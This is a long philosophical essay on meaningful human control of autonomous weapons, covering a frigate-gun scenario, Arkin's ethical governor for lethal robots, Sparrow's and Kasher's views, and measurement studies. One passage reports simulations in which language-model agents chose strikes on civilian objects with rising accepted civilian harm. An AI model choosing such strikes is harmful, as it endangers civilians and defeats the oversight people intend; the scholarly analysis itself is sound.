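Suppose a frigate in open water carries a rapid-firing gun for shooting down missiles. At 21:00 the captain receives a warning, checks that the sea and the airspace are clear, and selects automatic mode. At 21:20 a missile appears, and the gun destroys it within three seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The captain leaves the gun on. At 23:00 a second missile arrives, and the gun fires again. By then a passenger ferry has come close enough that falling debris could hit it, though nobody is hurt.

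If people must be able to abort each attack, nobody controlled either engagement. The other accounts offer more support for saying that the captain controlled the first one. She knew her weapon and her surroundings, and her information was still accurate twenty minutes later. That meets Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, and it meets Roff and Moyes's too if the gun has some automatic cut-off, such as a limit on the directions in which it can fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also ask what would have happened if the object had been a friendly jet. If the gun would have fired at that too, its success against the missile doesn't show that it tracks the captain's reasons. Her check of the airspace strengthens the case for control, because it is part of the mechanism and makes a stray jet unlikely.

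The standards disagree more clearly about the engagement at 23:00. The second missile plausibly belongs to a new attack, and nobody gave a new order, so by Roff and Moyes's standard the engagement is outside human control, however well it turned out. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether people need control over each individual attack. An officer who had noticed the ferry, judged that the missile was the greater danger and deliberately left the gun on would seem to meet their conditions without giving an order. If nobody had noticed the ferry, nobody would have had the information needed to judge whether firing was lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the gun and crew together would have held fire if the reasons against firing had been strong enough. An attentive officer makes that likely, even if she never touches the switch.

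| | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a human be able to intervene during the attack? | Apparently not, if something else can | No | No |
| 21:20, clear sea and airspace | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled, if gun and crew would have spared a friendly jet |
| 23:00, attentive officer, no new order | Not controlled | Controlled | Controlled, on a similar condition |
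| 23:00, nobody has noticed the ferry | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled, unless the gun itself would respond to the ferry |

They also disagree about who must understand the gun. Tracing requires only one suitable person to understand it, and that person could be a designer on shore. Roff and Moyes want the user to understand it, and Horowitz and Scharre want trained operators, so for them the designer's understanding isn't enough if the captain lacks it.

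None of the three accounts clearly supports premise (2). But that isn't yet a case for an off-the-loop weapon. On the two more permissive accounts, the second engagement stays under control because an officer could have switched the gun off before the missile came.

### Whether a narrow task changes the verdict

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robots of their time failed the tracking condition. These robots could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires of soldiers, including judgments of necessity, distinction and proportionality. They also could not adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield, where a weapon might have to tell ordinary civilians from civilians who appear to have joined an armed resistance. A robot that could decide to start an attack without human supervision "in an unstructured environment" would therefore be outside meaningful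 human control.

The argument depends on the last condition, which a ship's gun over open sea may not meet. Tracking requires a system to respond to the reasons that are relevant in its circumstances, not to have a general capacity for moral understanding. When the only fast objects around are missiles, those reasons may be few. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a restatement of the account, adds that to track reasons, a system must reliably perceive its surroundings, identify the relevant features and pick out qualifying targets. This is much easier for a radar following missiles than for a camera in a crowded street.

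People can also make tracking easier by changing the environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians could still be under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Clearing the airspace around a gun has much the same effect.

The paper says in a footnote, citing Arkin and Kasher, that one might argue that some defence systems are both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control, but it doesn't name one. An earlier footnote says that Patriot and Goalkeeper, a naval gun similar to Phalanx, arguably aren't fully autonomous, because a human has to act in the clearance procedure before either system attacks a target.

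So the failure of battlefield robots does not automatically carry over to a weapon with one narrow task, but the circumstances in which it is used must be narrow too. A gun's task is the same near a busy airport as in mid-ocean, but near the airport there are far more reasons to hold fire. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. If a gun destroys a friendly jet because the jet is fast and approaching, it has hit an incoming object, as the officer wanted at that moment, but defeated the purpose for which she switched it on. During the seconds when nobody can intervene, either the gun must respond to every reason that might arise, or people must have made sure that only reasons it can respond to will arise. Wood has objections to the tracking condition itself, but he too relies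 on limiting the circumstances in which the weapon is used.

### Attempts to measure control

If a system must "verifiably" respond to human reasons, someone has to be able to test it. Researchers have begun to turn the conditions into measurable properties, mostly in experiments with cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, adopts a version of tracking in which the car's behaviour should match the reasons of people such as the driver at four levels: moral (obeying regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A later study by Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the study found gaps between what drivers expected and what happened, and inconsistent adherence to protocol. The method can locate failures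 of control, but it doesn't produce a score showing whether a system passes.

The most detailed attempt is by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They started from four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing:

1. People have clearly defined the conditions, moral as well as technical, in which the system may operate, and there are mechanisms to keep it within them.
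2. The humans and the system have compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. The humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
4. Each action of the system is linked to at least one human who is aware of being responsible.

George and colleagues had 24 drivers overtake traffic on a country road in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. In every automated trial, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a collision. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In the other, the driver took over by turning the wheel hard enough. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible and understood by the car.

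Drivers reacted faster when they steered together with the automation, and they left more time before a possible collision. The more they fought the automation over the wheel, the less they felt that the car understood them. George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but those who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control. Perhaps confident drivers waited longer before they intervened, or perhaps some drivers misjudged how much control they had. Either way, the result is a reason not to measure control by asking operators whether they feel it. The sample was small and came from one university community, and George and colleagues present the findings only as preliminary evidence for their method.

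The experiment is of limited use for a gun that fires too fast for anyone to stop, because the drivers could always prevent the crash by intervening. George and colleagues also left the first property, which matters most for the frigate's gun, out of their questionnaire because the permitted conditions were the same in both modes. A comparable test might send a simulated ferry or airliner toward a ship whose gun was already in automatic mode and record whether anyone switched it off in time.

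## Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. With his ethical governor, he tries to give a machine rules that capture some of the legal reasoning Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found lacking in robots. If it worked well enough, a weapon could hold fire for the right reasons even in the seconds when no person could stop it.

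### The low standard that soldiers set

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to behave better in battle than people, though not perfectly, and he thinks people have set a low standard. His main evidence is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by an Army mental health team. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and the team's earlier reports had not dealt with battlefield ethics.

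About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Some 17% agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. For other questions Arkin gives separate figures:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
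| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gives the same figures for mistreatment and for dignity and respect.

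The survey is good evidence that many soldiers fall short of the standards they learn in training, but it doesn't measure how often they kill unlawfully. It relies on troops' own reports, which include lesser offenses such as breaking a door. It also can't show that a robot would do better. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. This is the survey's most useful finding for Arkin, because a robot doesn't have to be built with anger.

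Arkin gives six reasons to think robots could outperform soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Its sensors may be better than human eyes and ears. It need not panic or want revenge. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that contradicts their expectations. Arkin says this probably contributed to the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could report any crimes it observes, which might deter soldiers from committing them.

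Only some of these are reasons to let the robot decide when to fire. A soldier who steers a robot from a safe distance doesn't need to protect himself either, a person can use the robot's better sensors, and a robot can report crimes without being armed. The case for autonomy therefore depends mostly on the claim that people are too emotional, too attached to their expectations, or too slow. Arkin thinks people still have these failings when they fight from a distance. He notes that abuses have occurred with Predator and Reaper drones under direct human control, and he worries that killing from far away numbs people to what they are doing.

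### The four components

Communications of the ACM reports that Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000. He planned to survey opinion in the first year, design the system in the second, and build and test a proof of concept in the third. He published the design in a 2007 report and a 2009 book. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides for a university course, names its four components, and the report's abstract, which appears in FoAM's *robot ethics*, describes what each is for:

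- The **ethical governor** suppresses an unethical action after the robot's control system has proposed it and before the robot carries it out.
- **Ethical behavioural control** builds the constraints into the robot's behaviours from the start, so that it proposes fewer unethical actions.
- The **ethical adaptor** restricts the robot's behaviour after it has done something wrong. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab lists a paper on it with the subtitle "Behavioral Modification Derived from Moral Emotions". Arkin would leave out fear and anger but keep something like guilt, in the form of a quantity in the software.
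- The **responsibility advisor** tells operators what they are taking responsibility for when they deploy the robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype that gives this advice before a mission.

The name "governor" comes from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the hardware that carries it out, and is meant to force a second check before any lethal act. Engineers could add it to a robot that has none of the other three components.

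### Prohibitions and obligations

The robot's controller proposes a response, which may be lethal. Lethal responses are either permissible or impermissible, and the governor must ensure that the robot never carries out an impermissible one. It lets a permissible lethal response through but replaces an impermissible one with the null response, so the robot doesn't fire and continues its mission.

Nobody could list the two subsets in advance, because whether an attack is permissible depends on the situation. The governor therefore tests each proposed attack against a set of constraints, each of which is a logical formula that comes out true or false. A prohibition describes conditions under which the robot must not attack, and an obligation describes conditions under which its orders require an attack. If F is the set of active prohibitions and O is the set of active obligations, the rule is:

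ρ is permitted only if (every c in F is false) and (at least one c in O is true).

The software checks the prohibitions first, and no obligation can outweigh them. If an attack is neither forbidden nor required, the robot doesn't fire. In this respect the governor is stricter than the law of war, which generally allows attacks on military targets without requiring them.

One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. Its formula is roughly "the target is identified, and the target is close to a cultural landmark". If both parts are true, the robot may not attack.

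The robot's perceptual system has to supply the facts used in the formulas. It assigns each object a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, λ. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission, and an object is eligible for attack only if λ reaches τ. If λ is too low, the robot could move closer or try another tactic to raise it.

The rule blocks an attack if no obligation requires it, but it does not block an attack just because a relevant fact is missing. If a hospital is not on the mission map and the sensors fail to detect it, the formula that prohibits attacking hospitals will evaluate to false and will not block the attack. The governor can therefore follow its rule exactly and still allow an attack that the rule was written to prevent.

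### The convoy and the taxi

An attack that passes both tests must also be proportionate. The governor handles this by searching for a way to carry out the attack that does acceptable damage. Arkin's laboratory built a prototype in a robot simulator and gave each weapon on a simulated drone a set of invented figures, including these for an attack on a small convoy:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Danger radius for noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
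|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Each target also has a military necessity from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows even high damage. These values are hypothetical too. The search then goes as follows:

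1. Take the most effective weapon for the target.
2. Consider every release position from which the weapon would neutralise the target, and discard those that violate a prohibition.
3. Estimate the structural damage and casualties for each remaining position, and keep the position with the lowest total.
4. If that total is acceptable at the target's level of necessity, permit the attack. Otherwise try a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, do not fire.

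In one demonstration, the drone patrols two "kill zones", the only areas where it may attack. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and the targets in the area have a necessity of 2. To test the governor, Arkin's team made the controller propose an attack on every enemy the drone identified.

The drone finds an enemy convoy in the second zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements about the target and its surroundings, and checks them against the prohibitions. It finds no violations, and it finds that one obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", is true. It then searches for a proportionate attack. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects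 medical facilities, or the apartment building, because that would be too much harm for a level 2 target. Finally, it finds a position that spares both buildings, and it permits the drone to drop a GBU-12, although this may kill the people in the taxi.

The demonstration shows that the software can apply its rules in the intended order. In a second scenario, the governor blocks an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. However, the simulation gave the governor correct identifications, so it did not test whether a real drone could make them. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research.

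The proportionality step also leaves out options that a careful commander would consider. The published search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful way to use the bomb without checking whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. A Hellfire would probably have missed the convoy, but a commander might still have preferred it for a target of low importance. The search also omits waiting for the taxi to leave, although changing the timing of an attack is one of the simplest precautions.

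### Control or a replacement for it

People make many of the decisions in Arkin's design, most of them before the robot meets a target. They translate the laws of war into constraints, which can be changed only with "two-key" permission. For each mission they add the rules of engagement, mark the kill zones, set the thresholds for certainty and grade the importance of the targets. They must also authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin writes that the obligation behind each attack must derive from a human commander. He says a human is "still in the loop, so to speak", because commanders define the mission.

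This is a looser sense of "in the loop" than the usual one, since nobody has to approve the attack on the convoy. The commander's order covers any convoy in the zone, and no person weighs the lives in the taxi against that convoy. Someone decided in advance that a level 2 target could justify low collateral damage, but without knowing about the taxi. Under the governor, people remain in charge of the standards and the mission, while software applies the standards to each case.

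Arkin also provides for control during the mission. When the prototype blocks an attack, it gives the operator the reason, and an operator can override a constraint by deactivating it. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) recommends that engineers design autonomous weapons with "runtime human overrides to ensure meaningful human control", which he says everyone wants. So he doesn't clearly oppose premise (2), that control requires a human able to intervene in each attack. A robot with a working override has a human on the loop and isn't fully autonomous in the sense used here.

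An operator who can stop an attack that the governor has permitted adds a safeguard, while one who can lift a prohibition removes one. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says that being human is the weakest point in the chain from finding a target to killing it. If so, it would be odd to let an angry soldier switch off the rule protecting hospitals. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he lists overrides in the hands of reckless people among the objections to his own project, and adds that robots must be able to refuse an order they determine to be unethical. An override that could stop attacks but not force them would fit his reasons best.

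If the operator has no time to use the override, the governor is the only remaining check. It could then count as the "other system" that Roff and Moyes accept as a means of timely intervention. It could also help a weapon meet the tracking condition, since it makes the weapon respond to some human reasons, but only those that someone has encoded and that the sensors can detect. Without a usable override, the governor is a detailed form of control before activation, and how much control it gives depends on how well people have foreseen what the robot will encounter.

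### Can sensors supply the facts?

Sparrow presents the dispute as two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. The first is about whether robots can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Sparrow cites critics such as Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. They object that existing robots are nowhere near outperforming people at the distinctions the law requires. The governor can't help with this because it works from the perceptual system's output.

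Part of the difficulty is recognising objects. A robot that hunts armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving and in poor light. It must also find and count unarmed people, including children, to estimate the harm an attack would do.

Other facts may not be visible at all. In some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground. An unconscious soldier is not a lawful target but may look just like one lying in ambush. A warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat, may have the same radar profile as one that can fight. People often recognise such cases because they know how others behave.

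Arkin accepts that these problems are hard, but replies that a robot can take risks to resolve them that we couldn't ask a soldier to take. For example, it can approach a suspicious man and wait to see whether he shoots. This is a good reply when waiting will settle the question, but a poor one when the robot has to act at once or when further observation won't provide the information it needs. The approach also works only if the robot's confidence estimates are reliable. If its classifier assigns 99% confidence to a wrong answer, that answer will pass the threshold and the robot won't gather more information.

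Sparrow wrote in 2016 that he could hardly imagine a computer making some of these judgments without human-level general intelligence. Software has since become much better at describing scenes and discussing their context, so his prediction is now weaker evidence. A more modest version of his objection still holds, which is that someone has to show that the perceptual system is reliable where the weapon will operate. Arkin does not attempt this in his demonstrations.

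### Can rules capture judgement?

Sparrow's second objection in the first round would apply even if the sensors were perfect. He thinks the governor presupposes "an impoverished account of ethics", one made of clear, clearly ranked rules. In his view, ethical thinking depends on what actions mean. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on intention, rights and legitimacy, and a list of rules that separates murder from other killings wouldn't explain why murder is a great evil. He concludes that a machine could behave ethically only by becoming a full moral agent.

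The objection becomes more practical when applied to proportionality. The permissible number of civilian deaths depends on the advantage an attack will bring, on the alternatives, and on whether another chance will come. These depend on the wider battle and how the enemy will react. In the prototype, a person has to represent all of this with a single number from 1 to 5 before the mission. The governor therefore doesn't make the judgement itself, but relies on one that a person made earlier and with less information.

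Even simple rules change when engineers encode them. The prohibition on attacking cultural property became a ban on attacking any target near a cultural landmark. This protected the funeral, but with a different choice of distance it might not have. Schieman identifies three difficulties for any machine that must follow the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, the meanings of their terms vary, and applying them requires global reasoning. Arkin largely agrees, writing in his UNODA chapter that ethical rules are usually abstract, imprecise and open to interpretation, and that they often conflict in particular situations.

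His answer is "bounded morality", which means that a robot need only meet moral standards in the situations it was designed for, and does not need all the moral faculties of a human being. The military ethicist Lucas (2013) makes a similar point, asking why anyone should discuss machines with something like moral cognition when what we need is machines that function reliably, safely and lawfully.

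This argument seems to rebut the claim that only a moral agent could follow the law well enough. A robot doesn't have to understand why murder is evil to avoid shooting at a hospital. But the argument meets the proportionality objection only if the mission is so narrow that a person can make the difficult judgements in advance. Article 36 would still object that the legal duties require a person to judge each attack, however good the machine's results are.

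Sparrow also considers whether human oversight could solve the problem. A robot could let people watch its reasoning, or ask them for instructions when it meets a case it can't resolve. He replies that a robot which has to contact a human operator loses the advantages of speed and of working without a radio link, and that recognising a hard ethical question is as difficult as answering it. The first reply is strong, particularly for a gun that has three seconds to fire. The second is less convincing, because a robot could ask for help whenever anything resembling a civilian came within a fixed distance, which wouldn't require it to understand ethics. It would, however, ask too often.

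### Better than soldiers, or good enough

In the second round, Sparrow thinks Arkin has two better arguments. The first is for restricting where robots operate and what they attack. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and tanks and military aircraft look different on sensors from most cars and airliners. Sparrow says that in such domains the claim that robots will never reliably distinguish military from civilian targets "simply looks false". He adds that recognising a disabled or surrendering enemy is still hard even there. Someone must also ensure that destroying any military object in the area would be justified. A commander could do more of this in advance for a patch of open sea than for a town.

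Arkin also argues that robots need only do better than soldiers. Sparrow objects that this is the wrong standard. If other soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten enemy fighters, that doesn't excuse a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two. We can demand perfect compliance from soldiers because each of them could comply, even though we know that many will not. In Sparrow's view, using a machine that we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

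The objection uses "expect" in two senses. We expect soldiers to obey the law in the sense that we demand it, but we can also predict that some of them won't. Nobody can make a moral demand of a machine, so we can only predict what it will do. A commander choosing between soldiers and robots can make predictions about both, and it isn't obviously wrong to choose the option that will probably kill fewer civilians. People who care about rights as well as the number of deaths can accept this when everything else is equal. But they can reasonably deny that fewer deaths settle the matter, since a soldier who breaks the law has wronged someone and can be held responsible, while a robot's error may leave a responsibility gap.

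Some defenders of robotic weapons add that civilians might prefer them. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow doubts that such a preference amounts to consent, because the civilians are choosing between two threats that others have imposed on them. The preference is still evidence about which weapon does less harm, the consideration Arkin relied on.

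Nobody has shown that a robot with a governor makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The survey also describes soldiers fighting insurgents in Iraq, but Arkin recommends robots for high-intensity wars between states, not for counterinsurgencies. It therefore provides little evidence about how soldiers behave in the wars where he would use them.

### The argument from respect

Sparrow has one more objection, which would hold even if robots made no mistakes. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, we must do to him as a subject. To respect an enemy's humanity, an attacker must have some relation to him as a person. Sparrow argues that this relation is missing when a robot decides to kill him, because in a sense nobody has decided whether he should live or die.

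He then raises a problem for his own argument. A robot that isn't a moral agent may just be a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing and the relation holds between the officer and the victim. The officer may not know whom the robot will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away often doesn't know either. On this view, using a robot does not necessarily make the killing disrespectful.

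Sparrow therefore falls back on social convention. What counts as mistreating a corpse varies between societies, but once people share an understanding of it, mutilating an enemy's body expresses disrespect and is wrong. He cites survey evidence that the public is hostile to robots that kill, and interprets this hostility as a feeling that such weapons treat human beings like vermin. He thinks this justifies a treaty against them, but admits the argument is weaker than many critics would like.

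The argument about respect would be much weaker if public attitudes changed. It also assumes that hostile respondents were thinking about respect, when they may have been thinking about accidents, and it does not apply directly to a gun that shoots at missiles with nobody on board. But a better governor would not answer the argument, because the objection isn't that the robot kills the wrong people.

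### The limits Arkin sets

Arkin wants autonomous weapons used only for specialised missions, such as room clearing, operations against snipers and guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone. He wants them to work beside soldiers rather than replace them. He says that robots will outperform people at obeying the law, but "not soon and not easily", and in 2017 he thought that ethical autonomy was probably a decade or two away from battlefield use.

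Arkin also supports a moratorium on deployment until these weapons can meet international standards, and he endorsed the call for one by the United Nations special rapporteur Christof Heyns in 2013. He would not oppose a ban if research showed that robots can't reduce civilian casualties, but he thinks a ban now would be premature and probably unenforceable. He and the campaigners therefore agree that armies should not yet deploy the weapons he has in mind, but disagree about whether engineers should keep trying to build them.

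Arkin's list of missions only partly fits his argument. Clearing rooms is a narrow task, but a room may contain a family, a wounded man or someone with his hands up, so the situations that require the most judgement from a robot are common. The domains that Sparrow accepts, such as underwater warfare, are better examples of bounded morality because both the task and the surroundings are narrow.

### Governors since 2009

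Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department intended to use Arkin's system, if ever. Researchers have nevertheless built related systems, mostly for civilian purposes. Arkin's UNODA chapter describes several of them:

- A governor for a small humanoid robot that intervenes when the relationship between a patient with early Parkinson's disease and a caregiver deteriorates. Its rules come from occupational therapy manuals.
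- Unmanned undersea vehicles at the US Naval Postgraduate School, which check their missions against ethical constraints. Researchers tested them on searches in which the vehicles had to avoid forbidden areas.
- British software for unmanned civilian aircraft, with formal verification that it selects the most ethical plan available.
- A robot architecture from Bristol with a separate ethical layer that predicts the consequences of actions. Its makers tested it on two small humanoid robots.

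These systems show that a separate layer of software can restrain a robot when the rules are clear and the environment is simple. None of the tests Arkin describes involved telling combatants from civilians.

Language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, can interpret a rule written in ordinary language, so they might supply what the 2009 prototype lacked. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models know military rules. With the help of language models and human checkers, they wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A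 model can choose this answer without being able to determine whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a governor has to do.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how models choose targets, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as agents in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. An index of the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This counts against the idea that machines will stay restrained because they do not panic or get angry, since something other than emotion can evidently produce a similar escalation. The models were general-purpose and had not been adapted for military use, and newer models may behave differently.

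Neither study tested a governor, but Drinkall's results are a reason to want one, because Arkin designed his to stop a controller that proposes unlawful attacks. Arkin's team noted that engineers could replace the prototype's simple logic program with a more sophisticated reasoner. A language model could in principle take that role, but the logic program always applies a rule when its conditions are true, whereas a model that answers 95% of questions correctly will sometimes fail to. It might be safer to have the model describe the scene and leave the final veto to fixed rules, though the veto would then depend on the accuracy of the description.

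## Kasher's military ethics and the limits of a rule-following weapon

Ronald Arkin's governor takes most of its rules from the law of war. Asa Kasher, who led the writing of the Israeli army's code of ethics, starts from what a democratic state owes to its citizens, its soldiers and the people they fight among. A weapon that followed his principles would sometimes have to put one group's lives before another's. It would also face the same objection as Arkin's design, that a machine could follow good rules perfectly and still lack a soldier's freedom to hold fire.

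### What Kasher has said about machines

Kasher's most direct remarks concern remotely piloted aircraft. Dan Arkin (2016), a journalist and not the roboticist Ronald Arkin, quotes them at length in *Killing from afar*. Kasher favours these aircraft because no pilot is in danger and the operator can watch the target for longer. He would add software that recognises children and other uninvolved civilians in the target area and aborts the attack. In his example, a yellow school bus stops beside a rocket store that the aircraft is about to hit. The software should call off the attack, as a person would, because the store "will not go anywhere". According to the same article, pilots in one Israeli squadron aborted 20% of their missions during the 2014 Gaza war because there were too many uninvolved people near the target.

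The proposal is modest because people have already chosen the rocket store and judged the attack proportionate, and the software can only stop it. By the Pentagon's definition, the aircraft would be semi-autonomous. A mistaken abort also does little harm, because the aircraft can return the next day. If a ship's gun misclassifies an incoming missile as an airliner and holds fire, there is no later opportunity to stop the missile. Abort software is therefore much less useful for the weapons that raise the question of meaningful human control.

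Kasher makes a bolder argument in an article that Dan Arkin quotes but does not name, so this account relies on Arkin's quotations. Kasher says that people who insist on a human operator in the loop whenever lives are at stake must prove that humans make fewer errors than computers or are better at correcting them. He sees no reason to assume either. He also argues that "there is always a person responsible" when a machine kills. The person who laid a landmine is responsible if it kills someone, and he says the same holds for the aircraft.

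The argument about error is incomplete because, if we have no reason to think that either people or computers are better, Kasher still has to explain why the burden of proof falls on those who want a human operator. There is some reason to put it on those who would do without one, since every copy of a program can make the same mistake on the same day, while a hundred gunners are unlikely to. The comparison with a landmine works best for equally simple weapons. A commander who launches a drone with a learned classifier is responsible for the launch, but the responsibility gap concerns whether it is fair to blame her if the drone unforeseeably attacks a lorry.

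Berman (2020), in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites Kasher on the army's values but attributes no view on autonomous weapons to him. So it is safer to ask what Kasher's principles would require of such a weapon than to credit him with a design for one.

### The army's code

The Israeli military's code, *The Spirit of the IDF*, includes two values that bear on weapons. Under "human life", soldiers may endanger themselves and their comrades only as far as the mission requires. Under "purity of arms", they may use force only for the mission and only to the extent necessary, and must do all they can to avoid harming noncombatants and prisoners. Gal asks whether fully autonomous weapons contradict these values in *Normative Consequences of Operating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Gal reports that the Israeli government denied having lethal autonomous weapons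 at the time, but wanted to keep the option of having them because they might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. This is also Ronald Arkin's main argument.

Arkin's prototype stops at the first weapon that passes. To follow purity of arms, which allows only necessary force, it would have to compare all the weapons that could do the job and pick the least destructive. It would also have to account for the mission's purpose, since force that fits the rules of engagement may be unnecessary once the enemy has started to withdraw.

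The code also expects soldiers to refuse some orders. Berman considers this integral to the army's ethics, and illustrates it with the biblical story of King Saul, whose guards refused to kill the priests of Nob. He doubts that programmers would build a weapon that could refuse in this way, because armies want weapons that obey. Engineers could program a weapon to reject listed orders, such as an attack on a hospital, but Saul's guards refused without relying on a list. Even human refusal is a limited safeguard, since Saul found another man willing to kill the priests.

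### Whose lives come first

Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a more controversial set of principles in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005). They ranked a state's duties to minimise harm to different groups in roughly this order:

1. The state's own citizens who are not fighting.
2. Other people who are not involved in terror and are under the state's effective control.
3. The state's own soldiers in combat.
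4. Other people who are not involved in terror and are outside the state's effective control.

People involved in terror come lower still. The disputed part is the ranking of soldiers above civilians the state does not control. Kasher and Yadlin argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a very good reason to risk his life for those civilians. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer objected in 2009 that this weakens the distinction between combatants and noncombatants, on which the limits of war depend. They held that soldiers must take as much care around foreign civilians as they would around their own.

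A machine would need more than a ranking. Suppose a gunman in a house has pinned down a squad, the house is outside the army's control, and an armed robot is supporting the squad. The robot estimates the deaths to expect from two courses of action:

| | Soldiers | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the house now | 0 | 2 |
| Wait while the squad clears it | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the robot applies the ranking strictly, it compares the soldiers' deaths first and fires. If it counts every life equally, it waits, because waiting leads to 0.7 expected deaths and firing leads to 2. If it gives a soldier's life some extra weight, it fires only when one soldier counts for more than 3.6 bystanders (1.8 extra bystander deaths divided by 0.5 soldier deaths saved). Kasher and Yadlin also require proportionality, so their ranking alone would not permit the attack. The ranking gives only an order of priority,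 so an engineer would have to choose how much extra weight a soldier's life gets.

If the bystanders were the state's own citizens, they would rank above the soldiers and the robot would wait. The robot would therefore treat the same house differently depending on the residents' citizenship, which a camera cannot detect. A ship's gun built to this ranking would have a similar problem with a passing ferry, whose passengers would rank above or below the sailors depending on their citizenship. Margalit and Walzer's rule is easier to encode in this respect because it does not require the machine to identify anyone's citizenship.

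Robots may also make the disputed ranking matter less. If only the robot is in danger, there is no need to weigh soldiers' lives against bystanders' lives, and the robot should approach the house despite the risk to itself. This fits both Kasher's praise of unmanned aircraft and Arkin's point that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure. The benefit would be smaller if armies used force more often because their own soldiers were safe. Gal asks whether concern about casualties among one's own troops could lead to overuse of unmanned weapons.

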